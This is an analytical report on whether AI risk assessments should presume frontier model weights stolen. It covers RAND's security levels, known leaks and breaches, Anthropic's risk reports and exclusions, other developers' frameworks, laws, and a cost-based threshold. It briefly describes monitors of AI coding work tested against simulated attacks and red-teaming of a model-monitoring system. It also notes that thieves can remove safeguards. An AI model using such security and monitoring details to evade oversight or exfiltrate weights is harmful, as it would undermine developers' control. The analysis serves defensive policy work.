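# Presumed compromise or demonstrated security: which default AI risk assessments should use for model weights

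## What it means to presume that model weights are exposed

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, convert a user's text into numbers, use their weights to calculate a result, and convert that result back into text. Developers of frontier models (models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do) often keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the output, so customers can use a model without having a copy of its weights.

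Anyone assessing a model's risks has to ask who can run it. A developer can filter dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts on its own servers, but these measures do not affect someone who runs a copy elsewhere. The assessor therefore needs to know whether anyone outside the developer's control has a copy. The evidence often does not settle this, so the assessment needs a default assumption. Under a *presumption of compromise*, the assessor treats the weights as exposed, meaning that an outsider already has a copy, until evidence shows otherwise. Under a *presumption of protection*, the assessor treats them as protected until evidence of a breach appears.

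### Why a copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, examines how attackers might steal weights and what it would take to stop them. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND puts the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). It judges the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is small and many engineers need to know it, and thinks a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

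*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, states that whoever acquires the weights could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. But an incomplete copy, for example, may not run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, compares a working stolen copy to an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The risks are similar, but a stolen model may come without any of the mitigations.

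Weights are also unusually easy to steal whole. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them, as a single digital artefact, with a developer's know-how, which is scattered across source code, documents, experiments and people's heads. But a frontier model's weights may run to terabytes, and RAND's 2024 study counted that size as an advantage for the defender, because a very large transfer is easier to notice or block.

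According to SecurityWeek, an advanced intruder can copy model weights and leave without altering the original file. The developer's service then runs exactly as before. Any trace of the theft will be indirect, such as an odd entry in an access log, a burst of outgoing traffic, a ransom demand or a copy that turns up for sale. A developer therefore can't tell whether someone else has the weights by checking that its own files are still in place.

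### The same facts, two answers

In a hypothetical case, a model's weights have sat on a rented computing cluster for six months, and no alarm has gone off. For four of those months, the developer has full records of who read the weight files and how much data left the network. For the other two, the records are patchy because an engineer misconfigured the logging. Nobody has reported seeing a copy of the weights.

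An assessor who presumes protection finds no evidence of a breach and treats the weights as protected, so the rest of the assessment can give the developer credit for its filters and monitoring. An assessor who presumes compromise needs evidence that nobody took the weights. Because that evidence is patchy for the two months, this assessor treats the weights as exposed. Filters and account bans can't stop someone who holds a copy, so the assessor has to consider what anyone who might have one could do with the unrestricted model.

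The two assessors agree on every fact in the file but disagree about what to assume where evidence is missing. An assessor who credits the developer's safeguards without mentioning theft has also made this choice, by in effect presuming that the weights are protected.

### Who has to prove it, and how well

The default determines who bears the *burden of proof*, which means having to produce the evidence and losing if it is missing or weak. The developer bears this burden if the weights are presumed compromised, but if they are presumed protected, it falls on whoever suspects a breach, often an outsider without access to the logs.

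The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be, which is separate from who bears the burden of proof. In England and the United States, a prosecutor and a civil claimant both bear the burden, but the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the claimant in most cases need only show that the claim is more likely true than not.

Suppose, for illustration, that a person who alleges a theft must persuade the assessor that its probability is above 50%, and a developer who denies one must show that it is below 5%. In the invented case, the assessor reads all the evidence and estimates 20%, so neither side meets its standard. The assessor then treats the weights as protected under a presumption of protection, and as exposed under a presumption of compromise. At 2% or 80%, the evidence would have settled the matter under either default. The default decides only the cases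 between 5% and 50%, which may be common when logs are patchy.

The standard of evidence for overturning a default can also cancel the default's effect. If a one-page letter from the developer's own head of security is enough to lift a presumption of compromise, the developer is hardly worse off than under a presumption of protection. A presumption of protection can be fairly demanding if the first credible sign of an intruder overturns it. Anyone who proposes either default should therefore state what evidence would overturn it.

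Lawyers call a presumption rebuttable when evidence can overturn it. For example, many legal systems let a court presume that a person has died after they have been missing for a long time, commonly seven years, so that the family can settle the estate. This differs from a finding of fact, in which the court would conclude from evidence that the person died. If the missing person returns, the presumption ends, and the court has no false finding to explain.

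An assessor can also presume exposure without asserting that a theft took place or accusing anyone. The assessor may even think a theft unlikely, as in the example, where its probability is 20%. Developers have some reason to worry that customers, investors or journalists will read "presumed exposed" as "hacked". That is a reason to word assessments carefully, but it does not affect which default is better.

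### Stealable, stolen, presumed exposed

Much confusion about weight security comes from running together three questions:

- **Could a named attacker steal the weights?** If so, they are *stealable* by that attacker. The evidence is about defences: who can read the files, what a hired team of testers managed to reach, how the attacker's skill compares with the obstacles.
- **Has anyone stolen them?** This is a question about an event. The evidence consists of logs, forensic work after an intrusion, or the appearance of a copy.
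- **What should the assessment assume?** This is a decision. It draws on whatever is known about the other two, and also on how bad it would be to assume wrongly.

A theft shows that the weights could be stolen, at least by that thief at that time, but weights can be vulnerable without ever being stolen. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, said at a congressional hearing that Americans were in no position to safeguard their model weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them. He was describing what China could do, not alleging that it had taken anything, though a hurried summary could easily make it sound as if he were.

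Developers can make the opposite mistake. When asked whether a foreign intelligence service could steal their weights, they may answer, "We have no evidence that anyone took our weights." That is only about whether a theft has happened. In the hypothetical case, the developer could truthfully say it had detected no theft, and the assessor would still know almost nothing about who could have carried one out.

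### RAND's five security levels

Whether weights can be stolen depends on the attacker, and much of the field now describes attackers using terms from RAND's 2024 study. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from national security, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class.

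| Level | What a system at this level can likely thwart | Attackers in the class |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts, untargeted or of moderate effort | Professional individual hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
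| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that top states can run over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top such institutions (RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim this) | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they rank highest |

The same state can appear in both of the last two rows. SL4 and SL5 differ largely in how much the state wants these particular weights and what it will spend to get them. RAND's threat models include insiders only from SL3 up, and RAND warns that this leaves out one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system. A developer with a sound SL2 system may therefore have little protection against its own staff.

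RAND gave each level a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimated to be the minimum for reaching that level. The number of independent security layers required doubles at each step, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND described the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and its experts disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, others that no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states. The levels are thus defined by outcomes, so a developer that has implemented every measure on the SL3 list has good but not conclusive evidence of having reached SL3. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to write out requirements for that level, keeps RAND's idea of a system that could plausibly thwart the top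 attackers.

Each level specifies an attacker, and every security claim must do the same. "Our weights are secure" is incomplete because it doesn't specify which weights are secure, where, over what period, or against which attacker.

Where the weights are stored matters because developers rarely keep a single copy. RAND listed five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. It noted that a thief can take a less secure copy even if the main one is well defended.

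The period matters because attackers can try again. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a system has a 90% chance of stopping any one operation of a given class, which most people would call "likely". If ten such operations come in a year and their outcomes are independent, the probability that the system stops all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 65%. Real attempts are not independent, since defenders and attackers both learn from failed ones, but repeated attempts still make a theft more likely, so a system can be correctly rated at its security level and still lose its weights over a long enough period.

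### The public record of theft

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. That finding doesn't rule out thefts that were unconfirmed or not made public. The report mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The lack of public cases is also weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

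The report also distinguishes theft from leakage, so its statement is consistent with RAND's remark that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. RAND was referring to Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023, and a Mistral model, which leaked in 2024. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them when a copy appeared online. Mistral, a French developer, attributed its leak to an employee of a customer with early access.

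In leaks of this sort, the developer gives a copy to an authorised recipient, who passes it on against the terms. Because nobody breaks in, the outcome depends on how many people received a copy and what held them to the terms, not on the security of the developer's servers. An employee who copies weights without permission is a different case, which RAND treats as an insider threat. Leaks are more likely than espionage to enter the public record, because leakers often post the files for everyone, while spies have good reason to keep quiet. For a risk assessment, the weights are exposed in both cases.

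The closest thing to a confirmed theft since then happened at Fireworks AI, which hosts and runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 the company discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. On 24 October an intruder got in again through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports, based on the company's updated notice of 9 November, that the hackers reached datasets and "other AI-related data". *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that the company's first notice said it had detected no access to customers' models or datasets, but that the update acknowledged unauthorised access to some customers' incomplete model weights. The Russian business outlet Инк also lists model weights among the compromised data.

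These reports give weak support for calling this the first documented theft of a frontier model. The weights belonged to Fireworks' customers and were, by the Taiwanese account, incomplete. None of the reports names a frontier developer's flagship model among the files, and access to a file does not prove that the intruder kept a copy. The first notice's accuracy is also unclear. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, a Ukrainian agency report relaying Bloomberg, ties the access to "partially created artificial intelligence models" to the earlier break-in. If that is right, Fireworks missed it in the first notice, but if the access came only on 24 October, the notice may have been accurate when Fireworks issued it.

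American legislators have begun asking developers about the security of their weights. In April 2026 the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published letters asking AI companies, among other things, whether they believed they could robustly secure their weights, which is a question about whether weights can be stolen. The letters requested answers by 26 May. On 30 September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to weights, and for details of the companies' defences, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

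Alper distinguishes such theft from Chinese companies' training of their own models on the outputs of American ones, which OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many times. This training can transfer some of a model's abilities, but not its weights. Alper writes that few cases of weight theft are known, which is less precise than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s count of no confirmed cases. Full answers to Khanna's letters could narrow that difference, but only for attempts that the companies noticed.

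## Which default developers and regulators apply now

Frontier developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and some also publish risk reports on the models they run. These documents rarely state a default for model weights, but an assessor can usually work out which one the developer used by asking:

- Which attackers does the developer claim to withstand, and which does it leave out?
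- What evidence does it offer?
- Has anyone outside the company checked that evidence?
- What changes if the evidence is missing or turns out to be wrong?

The last question best shows which default a developer applies. If missing evidence changes nothing, the developer presumes its weights are protected, however cautious its wording. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enough to work through all four questions in detail.

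### The attackers Anthropic claims to withstand

Anthropic groups its safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels. ASL-3, the stricter of the two it now uses, applies to models that could meaningfully help with the dangers Anthropic ranks highest, such as chemical and biological weapons. When a model needed the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic's October 2024 policy required the company to evaluate whether it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state campaigns. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from this group. It released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, later that month.

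Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, keeps the phrase about most attackers as an aim and lists three exclusions:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources, which can build new attacks on software flaws nobody else knows about
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights.

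An appendix on weight security describes a programme to protect ASL-3 weights against "most non-state attackers". It defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has or can request access to the relevant systems, regardless of skill. Critics dispute how many people this definition covers.

The two descriptions don't quite match. A state hacking group that sweeps many companies with ordinary techniques isn't specifically targeting Anthropic, so the exclusions leave it in scope. But the weight-security appendix says the ASL-3 protections are scoped against non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders, which seems to exclude such a group. An assessor who needs to know about untargeted state campaigns would have to ask Anthropic which description applies.

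ASL-3 is also easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. A developer could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, because SL3 covers insider threats, while ASL-3 excludes the insiders best placed to take the weights.

A security claim should also specify which weights it covers, where they are held and what period it applies to. Anthropic's appendix covers only ASL-3 weights, which leaves out less capable models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic offers Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the February report, through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as its own service. Anthropic does not say in the appendix whether the weights are equally secure in all of these places.

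Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it routinely trains exploratory model versions that it doesn't intend to release. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires risk reports to cover all publicly deployed models. The reports must cover internal models only if Anthropic decides that they could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than models in earlier reports, so an assessor can't assume that a risk report covers every set of weights worth stealing.

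### Ten controls and no test results

As evidence, the February report lists ten "notable" security controls. Three restrict where data can go: limits on how fast it can leave sensitive environments, a block on writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's perimeter, and barriers between parts of the network. Six restrict who can get in and how:

- A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights.
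- Staff log in with hardware keys, which a fake login page can't capture.
- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can reach systems holding weights.
- Employees' devices run only pre-approved software.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject privileged operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials.

The last control is central monitoring that looks for anomalies automatically.

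Several of these controls suit the problem well. The limit on outgoing data, for instance, slows theft because the weights are so large. Anthropic called this control "preliminary" in May 2025, when it counted more than 100 controls in all. The 2026 list omits that word, but it also omits the size of the limit and how long a theft would take under it.

The appendix reports no tests of the controls. Anthropic writes that it has "attempted to broadly align" the programme with three established standards, which is weaker than saying that an auditor found it compliant. Elsewhere, the report gives test results for a different safeguard, an AI monitor that reviews the coding work Claude does for Anthropic's staff. In an early pilot, the monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in one set and 98% of 46 in another. Simulated attacks may be easier to catch than real ones, but these figures give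 readers some evidence of how well the monitor works.

Details of a defence can help attackers, so Anthropic has a fair reason to publish less about weight security. For public safety, it redacted part of its description of the two-person approval rule. It could still show the details to an outside reviewer in confidence.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, the appendix on weight security has essentially the same ten controls and excluded attackers as the previous report, and Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of the controls without identifying which six. Readers therefore can't fully rely on any one of the ten.

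The August report also describes an incident in which contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks and that Anthropic states nobody took any weights. That is plausible, since an API key normally lets its holder query a model but not copy its files. The incident therefore provides little evidence of how the ten controls would perform against someone trying to steal the weights.

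### Who has to review the claim

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The July 2026 policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that an outside reader couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic's leadership consults on governance, can also request a review.

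According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic does not believe that its models have crossed the threshold, and the trust had not requested a review of the August report. The policy therefore did not require anyone outside the company to read the six redacted caveats. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did spend three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its models and found new weaknesses, but that work concerned the models' own behaviour, not theft of the weights by outsiders.

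Even a required review might not examine weight security in depth. Anthropic's criteria for reviewers include expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, but don't mention security expertise. Anthropic may split a report among reviewers by subject, so it could bring in a security specialist, but it hasn't committed to doing so. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but that review explicitly excludes substantive outcomes.

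### Leaving an attacker out

Anthropic takes a third course by putting state programmes out of scope. It neither presumes that they have the weights nor claims to have shown that they can't get them. This is more candid than a general claim that the weights are secure, because readers can see where the protection stops. But a risk report ends in an overall rating, which requires some assumption about the excluded attackers.

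The risk from an excluded attacker is roughly the chance that it gets the weights multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 10% chance of holding a copy and, if it has one, a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk from that state is then 0.3%. If all other routes to catastrophe add up to 0.1%, a rating that ignores the state omits three quarters of the total risk. Excluding an attacker amounts to setting its risk to zero, which is reasonable only if at least one of the two chances is very small.

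The February report explains that defending against sophisticated insiders and capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This is a good reason not to claim protection against these attackers, but it isn't evidence that theft is unlikely. If anything, it suggests that they would have a fair chance of succeeding if they tried, and excluding them doesn't show whether any has tried. A low overall rating must therefore rest on the harm being small even if such an attacker got the weights.

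In February, Anthropic had an argument for that. The main threat behind ASL-3 was that individuals or small groups with few resources might use a model to make known chemical or biological weapons. A capable state doesn't need Claude to make them. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help even well-resourced groups, though it attached "substantial uncertainty" to its low rating. It also thought the model was far from automating AI research. If those judgements were right, a state with a stolen copy could have done little additional harm through these routes, unless it passed the copy on or leaked it.

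The same argument is weaker for the models in the August report. One of them, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and keeps for internal use, diagnosed the cause of 62.8% of a set of past research problems at Anthropic, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, according to thezvi. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could fully replace its research staff. The test covers only part of what researchers do and leaves out tasks that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so the gap between 62.8% and 85% is hard to interpret. But Model 2 would be more useful to a state than Opus 4.6, and thezvi objects that Anthropic still treats states as beyond its scope even though the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad.

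Anthropic also gives reasons to expect theft to become more likely. According to the blog's account of the August report, weights run on more computing sites with uneven security, models improve faster than defences, and tighter controls on legitimate access make stealing the weights more attractive. These trends make it harder to justify leaving state attackers out of the rating, though they don't show that anyone has taken a copy.

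In May 2025, Anthropic gave a different reason for excluding insiders. According to the change log of its scaling policy, the relevant weapons threat required large numbers of people to have access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to provide that access. It also thought the few employees able to steal the weights would not significantly change the risk. But a single person can post a copy for everyone, as happened when LLaMA leaked in 2023. Anthropic's argument holds better for an insider who keeps the copy or sells it to one buyer.

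According to the same change log, the dangers of automated AI research generally didn't depend on theft at the level of automation then in question. The July 2026 policy sets a higher threshold, full automation or a dramatic acceleration of progress, and treats theft as a danger at that level. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that stolen weights won't significantly help anyone, including groups backed by the most powerful states, cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL4, according to the policy, which also calls for protection against insiders with the highest levels of access. It suggests about SL4 for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons too.

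These recommendations place the burden of proof on developers, as a presumption of compromise would. Anthropic does not accept that burden unconditionally. It says it is concerned that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. At the threshold for automated research, it plans to secure weights by completing ambitious security research projects and by logging and analysing all critical development work. According to the blog, Anthropic wrote in August that no frontier developer could currently withstand the attackers it excludes. If so, a presumption of compromise by states would apply to every frontier developer, which would make it less useful for comparing companies but would not make any company's weights safer.

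### When the evidence is missing

Anthropic treats missing evidence about a model's dangerous abilities differently, counting it against the model. Since October 2024, its policy has required the company to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a dangerous threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it applied them because it could not rule out the need.

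Anthropic has no equivalent rule for weights. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to act promptly to reduce interim risk to an acceptable level if it couldn't put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately. The July 2026 policy requires a stronger response in one situation. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Even under this commitment, a weak security case leads Anthropic to delay development, not to assess the model as if someone already had the weights.

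Anthropic revises its ratings when it finds that a safeguard failed. In the August report, it disclosed that traffic from contractors had run for about eleven months without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. It then raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". Correcting a past rating in public is to its credit, but the change came only after Anthropic had discovered the failure, as it would under a presumption of protection. Judging by its published documents, Anthropic presumes protection against the attackers in its scope and makes no explicit assumption about other attackers.

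### Other developers' frameworks

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks. Developers revise these frameworks often, so an assessor should check the date of the version in use.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends security around SL2 for models that could significantly help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and higher levels, up to about SL4, for models that could speed up or automate AI research. An assessor can look up which attackers each level covers, but a recommended level isn't evidence that the company has reached it. Google DeepMind also notes that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

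xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 claims security sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. That is close to Anthropic's scope, in a single phrase, and it leaves states out without discussing them. The framework doesn't describe its controls in enough detail for a reader to test the claim.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires security controls for models that reach its "High" capability level and lists examples, including access management, layered defences and regular third-party audits. It goes further than Anthropic's appendix by mentioning outside audits. But OpenAI doesn't tie the controls to a RAND level, so an auditor could confirm that they exist without establishing which attackers they would stop. For models that reach the "Critical" level, the framework calls for halting further development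 until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The halt would affect what OpenAI builds next, but it doesn't change what an assessor should assume about copies of weights that already exist.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta restricts access to a core research team for high-risk models and adds protections against hacking and theft. For critical-risk models, it stops development and protects the weights as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The best protection a company finds practicable may still be too weak to stop the attacker an assessor is considering.

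None of these four frameworks directs the developer to treat weights as exposed when it can't show that they are secure. All of them leave the main judgement about security to the developer, even where they allow for outside advice or audits. They differ mostly in how precisely they specify an attacker, and Google DeepMind's is the most useful to an assessor in this respect.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria in December 2025. The criteria include whether a company sets thresholds for how strong its containment measures, which keep a model's weights from being stolen, must be as capabilities rise. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. The scores rate written commitments, so they don't measure how secure each company's weights are. They do suggest that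 an assessor who relies on a framework alone will often find that the developer hasn't defined adequate containment.

### Where the law places the burden

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply. A company that signs it must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including outside non-state attackers and insiders, and take measures to meet that goal. The developer therefore has to choose which attackers the goal covers and justify that choice. The code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

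The European Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a provider, evaluate a model itself and impose fines, including for incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could therefore use an information request to obtain the evidence that public reports leave out. But the law does not require it to verify every developer's weight security before a model goes on sale. A developer that fails to produce evidence may face a fine or an order to take corrective measures, but no rule then treats its weights as exposed.

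Anthropic writes that it uses separate documents to address regulatory requirements that its risk reports don't cover. An assessor who wants to know how Anthropic handles the insiders it excludes from the scope of ASL-3 should therefore also ask for the documents it prepared under the code.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. It doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer that promises little and keeps its promise can comply. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

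The European and Californian rules differ most on when a developer must report a theft. Under the European code, signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which weights leave the company, within five days of learning of it. Under California's SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer might never have to report a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service under SB 53, so an assessor shouldn't treat the absence of a report as evidence that the weights are protected.

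New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Like California's law, it relies mainly on developers' own accounts of their security. Faster reporting helps only with breaches that the developer has noticed and that meet the law's definition.

Illinois's SB 315, which thezvi lists among the legislation Anthropic has supported, goes further on verification by requiring audits from 2028. If auditors check only whether a developer follows its own framework, a company whose framework excludes state attackers could pass without anyone testing its defences against them. A failed audit would give an assessor strong grounds to doubt the developer's security claim, but the assessor would still have to decide whether to treat the weights as exposed.

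In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and several developers signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an external auditor. If the companies let the embedded evaluators examine the security of the weights as well as the models' behaviour, the evaluators could see logs and defences that no public report describes. No law requires the companies to give them that access, and neither the pledge nor the accord requires anyone to treat the weights differently if a finding is missing or unfavourable.

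## Choosing the default by the cost of being wrong

None of these frameworks and laws settles what an assessor should assume when the evidence about a model's weights is inconclusive. The assessor has to choose, and either choice can be wrong. Treating stolen weights as protected is a *missed exposure*, and treating protected weights as exposed is a *needless presumption*. If one error would do much more damage than the other, the assessor should accept a higher chance of making the less harmful one.

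### A threshold from two costs

Let *p* be the probability that the weights are exposed, *M* the loss from a missed exposure and *N* the cost of a needless presumption, with M and N in the same unit. The expected loss from each assumption is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the cost of being wrong:

- Treating the weights as protected: p × M
- Treating the weights as exposed: (1 − p) × N

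The assessor should treat the weights as exposed when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × N. Adding p × N to both sides and dividing by N + M gives the rule:

p > N / (N + M)

Suppose a missed exposure causes nine times the loss of a needless presumption, so M = 9 and N = 1. The threshold is then 10%. In the invented case from earlier, the assessor put the probability of a theft at 20%. Treating those weights as protected has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, while treating them as exposed has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The assessor should therefore treat them as exposed, even though they are probably safe.

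Someone who steals a weak model might gain little beyond what anyone can already download. If M is only 0.25, the threshold rises to 80%, and an assessor with the same 20% estimate treats the weights as protected.

| M, if N = 1 (illustrative) | Treat as exposed when p is above |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

The same reasoning appears wherever two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), a paper on fairness in machine learning, gives an example with a threshold of one quarter, which corresponds to the third row of the table. *Removable Defects* (2026), which discusses when an automated system should act and when it should escalate a decision, credits the rule to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970. It concludes that the threshold is an economic quantity and must change as the stakes rise. A developer or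 regulator who sets one threshold for every model will therefore have the wrong threshold for some of them.

M and N are hard to measure, but the assessor may not need exact values. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the formula to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal sequence of offers, and lists seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 9 in advance. An assessor of model weights could also list the plausible ratios in advance. If p is above the threshold for all of them, or below it for all of them, the choice of ratio doesn't change the decision.

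### What counts towards each cost

M covers only the harm that correctly presuming exposure would have helped to avoid. It is smaller than the total harm from a theft, because the presumption can't undo the theft. Suppose a theft would cause 100 units of harm, and precautions with a burden equal to 1 unit would prevent 10 of them. Missing an exposure then means a net loss of 9 units, while presuming one needlessly wastes 1. The precautions might include warning software companies about flaws the model can find, helping health agencies prepare, or no longer counting the developer's filters as protection.

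This definition also means that a potential catastrophe doesn't automatically make M very large. If M were the full harm from a global catastrophe, the threshold could fall to one in a million, and no realistic evidence would get p below it. But M is much lower if the available precautions would barely reduce the chance of that catastrophe.

Several things can make M large. *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda, says that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted model at scale, and that a rival country could make up years of technological disadvantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves lack the reputational, legal and commercial reasons that developers have to deploy a model safely. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on models that companies use internally, distinguishes a model's risk with its existing safeguards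 and tools from its risk if someone changes them. A thief can change both, so the second risk is the better guide to M.

M also depends on what is already available without stealing. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that sophisticated users can turn to open models, which are already powerful enough for many harmful purposes. He estimates that the best Chinese models have historically trailed the leading closed ones by about six months to a year, and the three he compares all have open weights. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that one of these, GLM-5.2, had won praise for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks autonomously. Rescorla is more cautious. He calls it competitive on some tasks and notes that the most capable models were all still closed. If open models keep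 catching up, stealing any particular model will matter less each month, so a presumption of compromise that makes sense at a model's release may not be worth keeping a year later.

It also matters who steals the weights. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay that urges much stronger security, concedes that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would do little for China. It argues that stealing a model able to automate AI research would let China speed up its own research at once and erase any American lead. If a criminal group stole the weights, the main concern might instead be that it would sell or post them. An assessor should estimate p and M separately for each attacker and add up the expected losses.

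N depends on what happens after the assessor presumes exposure. A developer loses little by adding a sentence to a risk report but can lose a great deal by delaying a release. The assessor can apply the rule to each response separately, taking M as the loss from leaving out that response. Suppose a warning to software companies has N = 0.1 and M = 4.9, while a delay to the next model has N = 5 and M = 5. The thresholds are then 2% and 50%, so if the probability of exposure is 20%, the assessor would recommend the warning but not the delay.

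### Reasons to presume compromise

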